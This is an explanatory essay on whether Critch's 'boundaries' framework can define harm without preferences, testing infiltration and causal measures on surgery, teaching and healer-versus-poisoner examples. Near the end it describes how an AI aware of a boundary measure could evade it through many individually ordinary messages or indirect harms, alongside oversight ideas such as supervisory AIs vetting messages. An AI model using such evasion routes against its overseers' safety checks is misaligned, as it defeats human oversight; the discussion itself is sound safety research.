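# Beneficial interventions that cross boundaries: medicine, teaching, rescue and consent

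## What a boundary is, and why helping someone seems to violate it

In AI safety research, a boundary is the part of the world through which a living system's inside and its surroundings influence each other. The researcher Andrew Critch introduced this usage in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), where his examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, and a national border. He meant a layer that physically or cognitively separates the system from its environment, rather than a social norm or a line that someone has merely chosen to draw. Whether that layer exists does not depend entirely on the system's own judgement.

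Several researchers have hoped to define harm in terms of boundaries. Very roughly, to harm a person is to get inside their boundary, and how much gets in can be measured. The definition is attractive because it doesn't mention what the person wants. But this also causes trouble, because people who help can cross boundaries too. A surgeon gets inside a patient's boundary, a teacher changes what is in a pupil's head, and a lifeguard drags a drowning swimmer somewhere the swimmer was not going.

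### Four parts of the world

The formal version, in Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), divides the world at each moment into four parts. The environment is everything outside the living system, and the interior, which Critch calls the "viscera", is everything inside it. The other two parts form the boundary between them. The environment mainly controls the perception channel (Critch's "passive boundary"), and the interior mainly controls the action channel (his "active boundary").

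A bacterium in pond water perceives through receptor proteins on its surface, which change shape when a sugar molecule binds to them, and acts through the flagella it swims with. Its interior includes its DNA and its chemistry, and its environment includes the water, the sugar and the other bacteria. For a person, the eyes and ears are perception, speech and movement are action, and the interior holds the organs along with the beliefs and desires. The four parts need not be separate regions of space, because Critch sorts things by what controls them, and location is only a rough guide to that.

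A pattern of causes makes the arrangement a boundary. The environment acts on the perception channel, perceptions act on the interior, the interior drives the action channel, and actions change the environment. The environment does not affect the interior or the action channel directly, and the interior affects the environment only through actions. So if the boundary is perfect, someone who knows the present state of the interior and both channels could not predict what the system will do next any better by learning more about the outside world. Statisticians call a layer that screens off one side from the other in this way a Markov blanket. Critch adds a requirement about decisions. A decision rule describes how the system turns its present interior and perceptions into its next state and actions. In a living system, the decisions tend to keep the whole arrangement going, whereas a rock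 does nothing to preserve its surface.

Real boundaries leak, and Critch offers all this as an approximation. Scott Garrabrant, whose work on the mathematics of agents covers similar topics, admired the post but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into two channels. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing credit among joint contributors, to assign each feature to whichever side controls it more. Garrabrant still expected some parts to look as if both sides controlled them, or neither. A hand, for instance, both grips and feels. This doubt matters because the theory treats an influence that comes through the perception channel differently from one that goes around it, and the two are hard to tell apart when it is unclear what belongs to the channel.

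### Counting what gets in

For the amount, Critch uses mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

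Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and Ben has not looked. Knowing what Ben believes about the coin doesn't help you guess which face is up, so the mutual information between the coin and his belief is zero. If Ben lifts the cup and sees the coin clearly, knowing his belief is enough to know which face is up, and the mutual information is one bit. If he looks in bad light and misreads the coin 11 times in 100, knowing his belief reduces your uncertainty from one bit to about half a bit, so the mutual information is about half a bit.

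Ben's bit came in through his eyes, a normal route for information. Critch's measure of a breach, infiltration, excludes such bits because it counts only influence on the interior and action channel that does not pass through the perception channel. If someone had used the coin to decide which of two drugs to inject into Ben while he slept, the bit would have counted. The measure doesn't depend on whether Ben was glad to know about the coin or whether the drug cured him.

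### Why leave preferences out

The more familiar plan for making a machine safe is to have it learn what people want and act accordingly. One difficulty is that what people want can change. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with technology that adapts to them. If harm is defined as the frustration of preferences, a system that can change what its victims want could stop harming them, by that definition, just by changing their minds. Another difficulty is that preferences may not be the right target. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment work tends to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, and that philosophers increasingly doubt this.

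Critch's own reason is that boundaries are more objective than preferences. Any observer can in principle find a boundary by counting bits of mutual information between variables, but has to infer a preference from behaviour. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* he also guesses that respect for boundaries tends to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, because very different creatures can share the concepts of information and causation. He labels this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem in it. He is not entirely settled on how boundaries and preferences relate. The same post describes preserving boundaries as a special kind of preference, while a later passage, which Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes, treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

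The claim to objectivity is somewhat overstated. A preference is presumably a fact about a brain, and in that sense as real as a membrane, though harder to measure. Mutual information is a property of a probability distribution, so two observers will calculate the same value only if they agree on the probabilities and on where the four parts begin and end. But these disagreements are about how the world works, and they seem easier to resolve than disagreements about what is good for people.

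David Dalrymple, a British-based researcher who goes by davidad, had a more practical motive. He wanted a rule that would keep a very powerful AI from causing a catastrophe, even before anyone had fully specified human values. In a comment preserved in Chris Lakin's compilation, he wrote that defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings was "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" a target as human values. Lakin, who collected much of the writing on boundaries and helped run workshops on them, named this hope in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023). The name comes from software, where an MVP, or minimum viable product, is the least one can usefully ship. On this plan, the first such AI would need to understand only the part of ethics that keeps people safe, with the rest left for later.

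In Lakin and davidad's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad said he wanted to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He agreed that someone would have to specify clean air, clean water and a manageable number of other things separately from boundaries, and he hypothesised that a short list of this kind could be enough for survival.

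He has since become much more hopeful about the route he was trying to avoid. In davidad and Alfour's *Dialogue* (2026), he says that frontier language models have grasped what it means to be good, which makes alignment far easier than he used to think. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview from later in 2026, he also drops his assumption that the main developers would coordinate on a safe way of using AI. He is one of the main backers of defining harm without preferences, and these changes give him less need for such a definition, but they don't affect whether one is possible.

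### The objection

The case against a boundary-based definition of harm has two premises.

Valuable interactions often change what is inside a person's boundary. Surgery changes organs, teaching changes beliefs, and a long friendship changes desires. In the discussion of *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, one reader objected to Critch's remark that living systems "sometimes do funky things" like opening up to each other. The reader compared this to saying that people sometimes do funky things such as getting out of their cars. The reader thought boundaries work so well for coordination that people had come to mistake them for an end in themselves, and had become lonely as a result.

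The second premise is that the measure counts changes to the interior. The calculation uses only a set of states and their probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a change is welcome or healthy.

By this measure, surgery seems to be a harm, much as a stabbing is, unless somebody tells the machine which changes are good. Nobody wants to call surgery a harm, but telling the machine that requires a statement of what is good for people, and the definition was supposed to work without one.

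The second premise is a little too simple. Infiltration covers only influence that bypasses the senses, so it mostly excludes ordinary lessons, but it mostly excludes lies and indoctrination for the same reason. There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion. A thermometer reading contains no information about what anyone wants, yet it helps distinguish a sick child from a well one. Some other quantity that is equally free of preferences might differ between a surgeon's cut and a mugger's. The objection doesn't prove that no such quantity exists, but it does put the burden on the defender to produce one.

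For some purposes, the defender can accept a definition that forbids too much. Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, in a 2023 explanation of davidad's plan quoted in Lakin's compilation, accept that the plan probably could not stop people dying of cancer, because cancer happens inside the boundary. It could still protect them from violence and pandemics. It is tolerable for an AI never to operate on anyone, because surgeons can still do so.

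But davidad also imagined an AI "night watchman" that would protect everyone's boundaries from everyone else. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* reproduces the utility function he proposed for it in 2022. Each citizen gets a score, which is zero if nobody violates their boundaries and negative otherwise, with a further deduction if they lack basic access to natural resources. The world's score is the lowest score of any citizen. If the function is read literally and surgery counts as a violation, the citizen with the lowest score at almost any hour may well be someone undergoing surgery, and the AI could raise the world's score only by stopping the operation. Lakin, who wrote the post, disagreed with this way of implementing boundaries.

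### Three surgeons

Roman Leventov raised the example of the surgeon in the comments on Lakin's compilation. He thought that one could formalise boundaries well enough, but denied that this would produce a simple set of winning moral rules, because it is easy to find cases where intruding is right and holding back is wrong. A surgeon acts ethically when intruding on a patient, and killing Hitler in 1940 would also have been ethical on most moral views. Leventov also described an opposite case, in which an AI respects everyone's boundaries but everyone dies. The AI takes over the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive.

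Lakin replied that the surgeon case involves no conflict if the patient has consented. He added that consent does not always cancel a violation, though it does here. In the economy case, he treated the withdrawal of promised support as a kind of theft. He was less sure about the Hitler case. He wrote that the theory might need to minimise the net number of violations, but that this came uncomfortably close to utilitarianism, and he partly conceded the point.

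Most people would reply that the surgeon may operate because the patient consented, and ethically that is probably right. But it is a weak defence of the measure, because consent is not one of Critch's four parts and is not a number of bits. To check for consent, a machine would need to know what the patient agreed to, whether she understood it and whether anyone had pressured her, which already involves finding out a good deal about what people want.

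Davidad also used a surgeon as an example in his dialogue with Lakin, but to make a different point. Lakin had asked him for an example of a "boundary protocol", an idea Lakin associated with Critch. A protocol is a procedure for crossing a boundary properly. In Critch's example from *«Boundaries», Part 1*, an employee who would like to hug the boss asks first. Davidad's example was a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. Without protocols, he said, the patient and surgeon could do nothing about an "overzealous boundary-protector" that stopped the blade from puncturing the skin. The protector would then harm the patient by preventing the tumour's removal. Davidad thought a working theory of protocols would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but he said he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

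Critch hints at how permission might be defined with a third case, which involves nothing we would ordinarily call consent. Two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, open their boundaries and exchange DNA. Critch calls this a crossing, because influence gets inside, but not a violation, provided that each paramecium's own decision rule keeps operating and is what opens the boundary. If that works, permission might be a fact about mechanism, which an observer could check without asking what a paramecium wants. It is much less clear how this would apply to a patient under anaesthetic, whose decision rule is more or less suspended.

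### What a successful measure has to do

An adequate measure must distinguish surgery from assault, teaching from indoctrination, and rescue from abduction, allowing the first of each pair and forbidding the second. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut to the same depth, teachers and indoctrinators both change beliefs with words, and rescuers and kidnappers both carry people off. A ban on blades would therefore stop surgeons as well as attackers, and an exemption for speech would allow indoctrination as well as teaching. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* presents boundaries as a bare minimum of safety, with no promise of good outcomes beyond it, so the measure has to allow surgery, teaching and rescue but need not require them.

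The measure has to do this without relying on consent or preferences. Consent is important, but a measure that relies on it is value-laden, meaning that nobody can compute it without information about what people want or ought to want. A machine that already had that information in reliable form would have little need for a boundary measure. The measure also fails if it relies on preferences indirectly, for example by defining "damage" as any change the patient would object to.

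## What infiltration measures say about a scalpel, a lesson and a lie

Critch's own measure is the obvious one to try before anybody invents another. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines infiltration, in slightly simplified notation, as

Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Here V is the state of the interior (V for viscera), A that of the action channel, P that of the perception channel, and E that of the environment. A prime marks the next time step. The formula gives the average number of bits by which learning E would help an observer who already knows V, A and P to predict V′ and A′. P already includes whatever the environment is doing to the person through the senses, so that influence adds nothing to the score.

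"Agg" combines the scores of all the moments into one. Critch leaves the method open, and suggests an average, a discounted average or the maximum. A stabbing that takes a few seconds barely changes an average over an eighty-year life. With the maximum, a second stabbing that is no worse than the first adds nothing. Most of the examples below have a single step, so all three methods give the same score.

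### Through the skin and through the ears

Suppose a surgeon can reach the appendix of a patient under general anaesthetic equally well from two angles, and picks the one nearer the instrument trolley. The trolley is part of the environment, and the patient doesn't perceive it. A complete description of the patient just before the cut doesn't determine where the cut will be, but adding the trolley's position does. The operation therefore scores one bit of infiltration. A mugging in which the attacker stabs from the left or the right, depending on which hand is free, also scores one bit.

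A scalpel registers as infiltration because it bypasses the senses. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plainer restatement of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation only as this kind of bypass. Its example is a bacterium, which things can enter through gates and ion channels or by piercing it.

Skin complicates this a little. It is part of the boundary, and Critch defines the perception channel as the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, which would include an open wound. If a wound counts as a perception and the time steps are short enough, the state of the wound at each moment already accounts for what happens to the tissue beneath it a moment later, and the scalpel's score falls towards zero. Whoever applies the formula therefore has to decide beforehand that being cut is not a way of perceiving. That decision seems reasonable and involves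 no preferences, but it can't be made by counting bits.

A fair coin is again under a cup, and someone who has looked tells Ben which face is up. A teacher would name the right face and a liar the wrong one, but Ben believes whichever of them he hears. In both cases he gets the information by hearing it, so once the observer knows what Ben heard, knowing which face is up doesn't help predict what he will believe. The lesson and the lie therefore both score zero.

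Counting what comes in through the senses as well wouldn't distinguish the teacher from the liar. The plain mutual information between the coin and Ben's belief is one bit with either of them, because a liar who always names the wrong face leaves Ben with a belief that is always the opposite of the coin, and so still varies perfectly with it.

A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* doubted that restricting influence to the ordinary channels gives much protection, since an attacker can use those channels too. The reader thought that people trying to understand a hostile environment might even piece together a harmful idea themselves from clues, so that it never passes through their senses in a recognisable form. The reader suggested that the only responsible course against a superintelligent environment might be to go completely blind for a very long time, though this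 would block every lesson as well as the lies.

### A healer and a poisoner

A very small model can illustrate infiltration by influences that bypass the senses. A sleeping patient is equally likely to be well or ill. A healer has a drug that cures an ill patient and does nothing to a well one. The healer tosses a fair coin and gives the drug only on heads. Nothing else changes. The patient neither perceives nor does anything, so A and P drop out of the formula, and infiltration is I(V′; E | V), where E is the result of the coin toss.

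If the patient is ill, heads leads to health and tails to continued illness, so knowing the result of the flip removes one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. If the patient is well, they stay well either way, so knowing the result removes none. The average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bit.

A poisoner follows the same rule with a drug that makes well patients ill and has no effect on ill ones. Each well patient contributes one bit and each ill patient none, so the average is again 0.5 bit.

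Doctors rarely choose treatments by coin toss, though, and infiltration is zero under two more realistic policies. If the healer always gives the drug, E never varies, so nobody can learn anything from it. If the healer gives the drug exactly when the patient is ill, as a good doctor would, E varies, but an observer who knows the patient's state can already predict it. Infiltration is also zero for a poisoner who always poisons and for one who poisons exactly those who are well, so the measure misses the poisoners one would most want to catch.

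A defender could reply that real scores would be above zero because no real observer is certain what a poisoner will do. But the score would then depend on how well the observer knows the poisoner. A stranger with a syringe would score higher than a notorious poisoner with the same syringe, because the poisoner is easier to predict.

Mutual information only measures variation among things that actually happen. The poison matters because of the difference between getting it and not getting it, which exists even if everyone gets it. To measure that difference, we have to work out what would happen to the patient if somebody set the environment differently. Measures that do this are causal rather than purely informational.

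### Setting the environment by hand

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) presents an early causal measure and compares measuring information flow to tracking water in a river. A hydrologist puts dye in upstream and looks for it downstream. Similarly, to find out whether information flows from one variable to another, one sets the first variable from outside and checks whether the second changes. In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(x) means forcing a variable to take the value x, as opposed to observing that it has that value.

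One of their examples has two cells that hold a 0 and a 1. In one version, each cell copies the other's value at every step. In the other version, each cell flips its own value regardless of the other's. Both versions produce the same endless alternation, so nothing computed from observations alone could tell them apart, but forcing one cell to a new value does. Over a single step, the information flow between the cells is one bit if they copy each other and zero if they don't.

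To calculate information flow for the patient, we first force the patient to be ill and find the probability of each act by the healer. We then force each of those acts in turn and calculate the mutual information between act and outcome. We repeat this with the patient forced to be well and average the two results. When the coin decides whether they act, the healer and the poisoner both score 0.5 bit. A healer who always acts still scores zero, because there is only one act to compare. The good doctor also scores zero, because forcing the patient to be ill makes the doctor certain to act, which again leaves only one act. The poisoner who watches for well patients scores zero for the same reason.

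The result changes if something else explains why the act matches the patient's state. Suppose an epidemic both makes the patient ill and sends the healer out, and the healer never looks at the patient. An observer would see the same pattern of illness, treatment and recovery as with the good doctor. But forcing the patient to be ill no longer brings the healer, so both acts remain possible and the flow is 0.5 bit. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, object to this kind of dependence. They think the strength of a cause should depend on how the effect responds to its causes and on how those causes are jointly distributed, regardless of why the causes are correlated.

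Their own measure treats a causal link as a wire and quantifies the impact of cutting it. The loose end still needs some input, so they feed it values at random, in the same proportions as before. They illustrate this with a vaccine that works badly in the elderly, who are also the keenest to have it. Cutting the wire between wanting the vaccine and getting it amounts to handing out the same number of doses at random. For the patient, the strength of the healer's influence is the average of

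log₂ [ p(v′ | v, e) / Σ p(e\*) p(v′ | v, e\*) ]

where v and v′ are the patient's present and next states, e is what the healer actually does, and the sum runs over everything the healer might do, e\*, at its usual frequency. The numerator is the chance of the outcome with the wire intact, and the denominator is its chance with the wire cut.

In the good doctor example, half the patients are ill, so the doctor gives the drug half the time. With the wire intact, an ill patient is certain to recover. With the wire cut, the drug is given at random half the time, and an ill patient's chance of recovery drops to one half. Each ill patient therefore contributes log₂(1/½), or one bit. Well patients stay well regardless and contribute nothing, so the average is 0.5 bit. The same calculation gives 0.5 bit for the selective poisoner. Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information,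 the kind in Critch's formula, never exceeds their measure and falls below it when one cause closely follows another. The good doctor is the extreme case, where conditional mutual information misses all of the influence.

Somebody who always acts still gets away with it, since feeding the wire in the usual proportions means feeding it the same act every time. To catch them, one has to consider acts that never occur. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) defines effective information as the mutual information between cause and effect after setting the cause at random, with all its values equally likely. If the act happens half the time, and the observer knows the patient's present state, the healer and the poisoner who always act get 0.5 bit each. (Strictly, the definition leaves the present state out of account, which lowers the figure to about 0.31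 bit for both.)

The table gives the scores in bits. Every entry holds for the healer and the poisoner alike.

| Measure | Coin decides | Acts exactly when the drug will work | Always acts | Never acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration, *«Boundaries», Part 3a* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, Ay and Polani, with the patient's state forced | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal strength, Janzing and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
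| Acts set evenly at random, patient's state known | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column shows the drawback of the last row. Somebody who stands at the bedside with a syringe and never uses it now scores as high as somebody who uses it every time. Janzing and colleagues considered a related quantity, channel capacity, which is the most information that any pattern of acts could transmit. They preferred not to use it, partly because it measures potential influence and they wanted to measure actual influence. In a theory of boundaries, the same distinction separates being able to cross a boundary from crossing it.

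*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) compares a dozen measures of causation and finds that anyone applying them has to choose which alternatives to consider and how likely to make each. One option is to use the frequencies that actually occur, but then the causal power of a light switch would depend on how often the people in the house use it. Treating all alternatives as equally likely also has absurd results. If a friend fails to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England also failed to water it, and she would be as much to blame as the friend. Comolatti and Hoel therefore favour alternatives close to what actually happened. That would excuse the Queen and presumably most passers-by, but not a person who holds a syringe and doesn't inject, because injecting is the nearest alternative.

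They also describe effect information, a score for single events that compares an outcome's chance given the action taken with its chance across all the alternatives. If the alternatives are equally likely, a healer who cures an ill patient gets one bit. A healer who stands by while the patient stays ill also gets one bit, because the patient was twice as likely to stay ill given that choice as across all the alternatives. Treating the cure as an influence but not the standing by requires a baseline, a course of events that counts as what would have happened anyway.

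### Swapping the names

All these measures give the healer and the poisoner the same score, and there is a general reason for it. Uncertainty depends on how probable the states are and not on what anyone calls them. If a patient is well with probability 0.3 and ill with probability 0.7, the uncertainty is the same as if the two figures were the other way round. Mutual information is a difference between uncertainties, so a one-to-one renaming of states leaves it alone too. Write s for the renaming that swaps "well" and "ill". Then

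I(s(V′); E | s(V)) = I(V′; E | V)

In the healer's world, heads makes the patient well and tails leaves the patient as before. Applying s gives the poisoner's rule, under which heads makes the patient ill and tails still leaves the patient as before. The swap doesn't change the starting chances, because they were equal. The renamed healer's world therefore gives every combination of V, E and V′ the same probability as the poisoner's world does, so the two worlds must have the same infiltration. By the same relabelling argument, two interventions get the same score whenever some renaming of states, carried out separately within each of the four parts of the world, turns the starting probabilities and rules of change of one case into those of the other.

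Causal measures also give the healer and the poisoner the same value. After the swap, forcing the healer's patient to be ill becomes forcing the poisoner's patient to be well. Each term in the sums of Ay and Polani and of Janzing and colleagues keeps its value under a new label, and a uniform distribution over the possible acts stays uniform. Causal measures can detect influences that other measures miss, but they are no better at distinguishing good influences from bad ones.

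Some measures do depend on how states are named. The average causal effect, one of the older measures that Janzing and colleagues discuss, is the chance of outcome 1 if somebody forces the act, minus its chance if somebody prevents the act. Call health 1 and illness 0, and the healer scores +0.5 and the poisoner −0.5. These scores have the right signs only because somebody chose to call health 1. If the numbers were swapped, the poisoner would get the positive score. The bit-flip measure is a less obvious case. It represents states as strings of 0s and 1s and counts how many digits differ after a small disturbance. Comolatti and Hoel found that it behaved unlike the others in one of their tests, and suspected that their arbitrary labelling of the states was the cause. The relabelling argument covers such a measure only if the renaming also preserves distances between states. So the defender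 could try to find a distance, defined by physics, that happens to treat healing and poisoning differently.

The proof also fails when the starting chances are unequal, but this doesn't help the defender much. If nine patients in ten are well, the coin-tossing poisoner can affect more people and scores 0.9 bit, while the healer scores 0.1. If nine in ten are ill, the scores are reversed. The measure therefore distinguishes the two only by how many people each can affect.

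### What happens the next night

The argument also requires that swapping "well" and "ill" preserve the rules of change for as long as the scoring goes on. It did in the model because patients left alone stayed as they were, but real illness has consequences. Suppose that on the night after the healer or poisoner visits, each ill patient has an even chance of dying and each well patient lives. Swapping the names no longer turns the healer's world into the poisoner's, because only one of the two states can lead to death, whatever it is called.

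If nobody intervenes, half the patients are ill at nightfall, half of those die, and 75 per cent are alive in the morning. The healer reduces the share who are ill at nightfall to a quarter, and 87.5 per cent survive. The poisoner raises it to three quarters, and 62.5 per cent survive. The survival rate therefore distinguishes the two interventions, and anyone can measure it without knowing what the patients want.

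Infiltration doesn't detect this. Once the observer knows who is ill at nightfall, knowing the coin toss doesn't help predict who will die, so the night adds no bits and both scores stay at 0.5. The scores differ if the healer and the poisoner return every morning and toss the coin again. Added up over all the days, the healer's score is two thirds of a bit and the poisoner's is one bit. But the healer scores lower only because some patients die before the coin comes up heads, after which the healer can't infiltrate them. If the disease killed every ill patient on the first night, the healer would save fewer people and score even lower, at half a bit. Breaking the symmetry lets a measure separate help from harm, but only if the measure tracks the right consequence.

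The lesson and the lie can be told apart in a similar way. As long as the coin stays under the cup, swapping "heads" and "tails" inside Ben's head turns the teacher's pupil into the liar's victim. When somebody lifts the cup, only the pupil sees what he expected. Keeping the two cases alike would also require renaming what Ben sees, and then his ordinary way of learning from his eyes would have to work in reverse.

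### Keeping hold of the boundary

Following a patient through the night, or a pupil through the next year, requires keeping track of the person's boundary while they move, eat, breathe and shed skin. People who work on boundaries have disagreed about whether a Markov blanket can follow a moving agent. If the variables in the model are points in space, no fixed set of them will always be a grasshopper's surface, because the grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* wrote that the blanket must either change radically when the grasshopper moves or become very large and complicated. Another replied that statistical independence defines a blanket, so one could build it from quantities that travel with the animal, but admitted to having no full answer ready. The post originally included an objection to Markov blankets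 from the researcher Abram Demski, but its author removed it after Demski changed his mind.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) demonstrates that Markov blankets can move. It describes an algorithm that labels each small piece of a system as inside, outside or boundary, and lets the labels change over time. The algorithm could follow a flame travelling along a fuse, even though the material that makes up the flame keeps changing.

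Choosing among blankets is the harder problem, because every particle has one at every instant. Beck and Ramstead add a principle of parsimony, under which the best boundaries are those that give the simplest description of the whole system. The algorithm still sometimes identified the burnt part of the fuse as the object, although their method of comparing models gave much stronger support to the more sensible answer. In a simulated cell, it found several objects, including the membrane and the nucleus, where a biologist would see a single organism. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) points out that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what the blanket should mean. Whether the boundary surrounds the patient or only the patient's appendix matters a good deal for a theory of harm.

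In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) tried a method closer to what a protective AI would need. The code searches for agents in unlabelled data by testing whether groups of variables have a blanket, allowing for a small leak. Zarncke agrees that a fixed set of raw variables can't form a blanket round a moving agent, and hopes to use features that stay constant as the agent moves. In the simulations, when agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, the algorithm soon classified them as a single agent, which makes sense because they were no longer independent of each other. But a surgeon also interacts heavily with a patient during an operation, and if the algorithm merged the two, it couldn't identify the incision as crossing a boundary between them.

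## Crossings that are ordinary or let in from inside

Infiltration measures how much influence gets into a person, so a healer and a poisoner can score the same. How the influence gets in may be a better guide. Davidad has proposed that an act pierces a boundary if it makes an ordinary model of the person predict less accurately. Critch has proposed that a crossing is not a violation if the living system's own decision rule lets it in. Neither proposal includes preferences, and both look promising for surgery and teaching, which mostly involve familiar acts that the person has allowed.

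### When the ordinary model stops predicting

A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked what it meant to "pierce" a membrane and listed seven awkward cases. Davidad replied in January 2024 that a boundary divides up a causal model abstracted from the physical world, so it isn't a surface in space. He said that piercing it means increasing that model's prediction error.

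The full definition compares three models. A detailed physical model predicts what would happen with and without a given act. The ordinary model describes the person using the usual four parts and allows only the usual arrows between them, so the environment can affect the interior only through the perception channel. The unrestricted model has the same four parts but allows any arrows between them, including one directly from the environment to the interior, and is as accurate as a model with those parts can be.

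To score an act, one measures how much worse the ordinary model predicts the person than the unrestricted model does, both if the act happens and if it doesn't. The act pierces the boundary if the gap is wider when it happens. The comparison uses the unrestricted model because people are hard to predict anyway. Neither model can predict a stray thought or a sneeze, so errors of that kind cancel, leaving only the error that comes from assuming the boundary works as it ordinarily does.

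Davidad's reply doesn't specify how to measure error. One natural choice is surprise, which is log₂(1/q) bits for an outcome to which a model assigned probability q. The gap averaged over many cases then splits into two parts.

Gap = infiltration + misfit

Misfit is the extra surprise from expecting people to react as they ordinarily do when their reactions have changed. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *«Boundaries», Part 3a* suggests the same quantity for measuring how badly a decision rule describes a living system. If the ordinary model is constantly refitted to current behavior, misfit disappears and only infiltration remains. So the definition adds something only if the ordinary model stays fixed, and davidad's references to typical human interactions and "operating conditions" suggest that he intends a fixed model.

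A fixed model can be used to detect a poisoner whom the infiltration measure misses. Suppose the ordinary model is exactly right about sleepers when nobody interferes with them, and that 1 in 64 well sleepers then wakes up ill. Someone who poisons every well sleeper scores zero for infiltration, because the poisoner's behaviour never varies. But the ordinary model gave each of these illnesses a chance of 1 in 64, so each carries 6 bits of surprise. Under the unrestricted model, which takes the poisoner into account, the illnesses carry no surprise. Without the poisoner there would have been no gap between the two models, so the poisoning scores 6 bits.

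A cure scores the same way. If half of all ill sleepers recover by morning anyway, a drug that cures every one of them scores only 1 bit. That is encouraging, because bodies often repair themselves, and medicine that helps them do so scores low. But a cure looks worse the more hopeless the disease is. If only 1 patient in 1,024 would have recovered, the same drug scores 10 bits, which is worse than the poisoner's score.

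### Seven rulings

Davidad applied the definition to all seven of the reader's cases.

| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, and so distracting someone | Probably not | Speech uses the usual flow of information through the senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Safety needs a separate goal of providing food and water |
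| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing a house in concrete with someone inside | Probably | People can ordinarily walk to nearby streets |
| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | They have the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone swayed by another person's advertisement | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without corrupting it |
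| Showing them the advertisement oneself | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works like ordinary human influence |

The ruling on speech covers cases that infiltration can't. Davidad sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. A sound could pierce a boundary by causing damage, which he describes as internal changes that don't fit a description in terms of mental states, or by being so extreme that the ordinary model no longer applies. A blast that bursts an eardrum would presumably count as piercing the boundary, but its infiltration would be zero because it arrives through the ear and is treated as a perception.

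Davidad's rulings on food and concrete are hard to reconcile. Imprisoning someone in concrete pierces the boundary because the ordinary model predicts that people can go where they like nearby, and the prisoner can't. But an ordinary model could equally predict that hungry people can get something to eat, and that prediction fails once somebody has destroyed all the food. Both acts take place outside the skin and take away an ability that nearly everyone has. Davidad's answers differ because the model he has in mind includes walking about but not finding food. The definition doesn't settle which abilities belong in the model, so somebody has to choose them before it can give an answer.

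He added that if a person is already effectively a prisoner, more concrete makes no difference. The ordinary model is already failing, and a second layer doesn't make it fail further. By this measure, the second captor does nothing wrong, no matter how much harder rescue becomes.

Another reader asked whether the answer about the withheld cure would be the same if the disease was about to breach the boundary and the cure would prevent it. It would, because the definition compares the world with an act to the world without it, and the two are the same when someone does nothing.

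Davidad called advertising a weak point of the concept. The definition counts an unprecedented superstimulus, something far more compelling than anything people normally meet, as piercing. It doesn't count advertising's existing patterns, because they have precedent, though he thought they were "already pretty bad". He wanted extra criteria against psychological harm, including superpersuasion, which is persuasion beyond what any human can manage. One option was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all, with human-level supervisory AIs rejecting any proposed action that amounted to a message. Another was the writer Mariven's criterion for deception, which requires modelling what people believe. A reader answered that a ban on communicating was probably not an option, since companies and states already use such systems as economic weapons.

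One more rule does not seem enough to fix this weakness. An AI that knows the measure can look for ways to influence someone through a series of messages that each stay within the ordinary range. Another contributor described an attack that avoids the measure. Bob remembers what kind of minds Steve cares about, then creates such minds and hurts them without telling Steve. Nothing inside Steve's boundary changes, and no prediction about him gets worse. The contributor thought that closing every hole a human could find would work about as well against a cleverer attacker as it would for boxing in a clever AI.

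### New operations and old abuse

Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that nobody has ever attempted, and a patient who would otherwise have died recovers. The operation scores very high because that recovery was very unlikely under an ordinary model. Fifty years later the operation is routine, and if the ordinary model now includes it, the same operation on a similar patient scores close to zero. The later patient is no better off than the earlier one. The score has dropped because surgeons did the operation many times in between.

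Davidad might not accept the low score for the routine case. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he calls even the agreed removal of a tumour a violent invasion, though such operations are common. This suggests that the ordinary model has a fixed list of channels, which doesn't include a blade however common surgery is. On that reading, every operation pierces the boundary, whether new or routine, and the test rules out surgery, as infiltration did.

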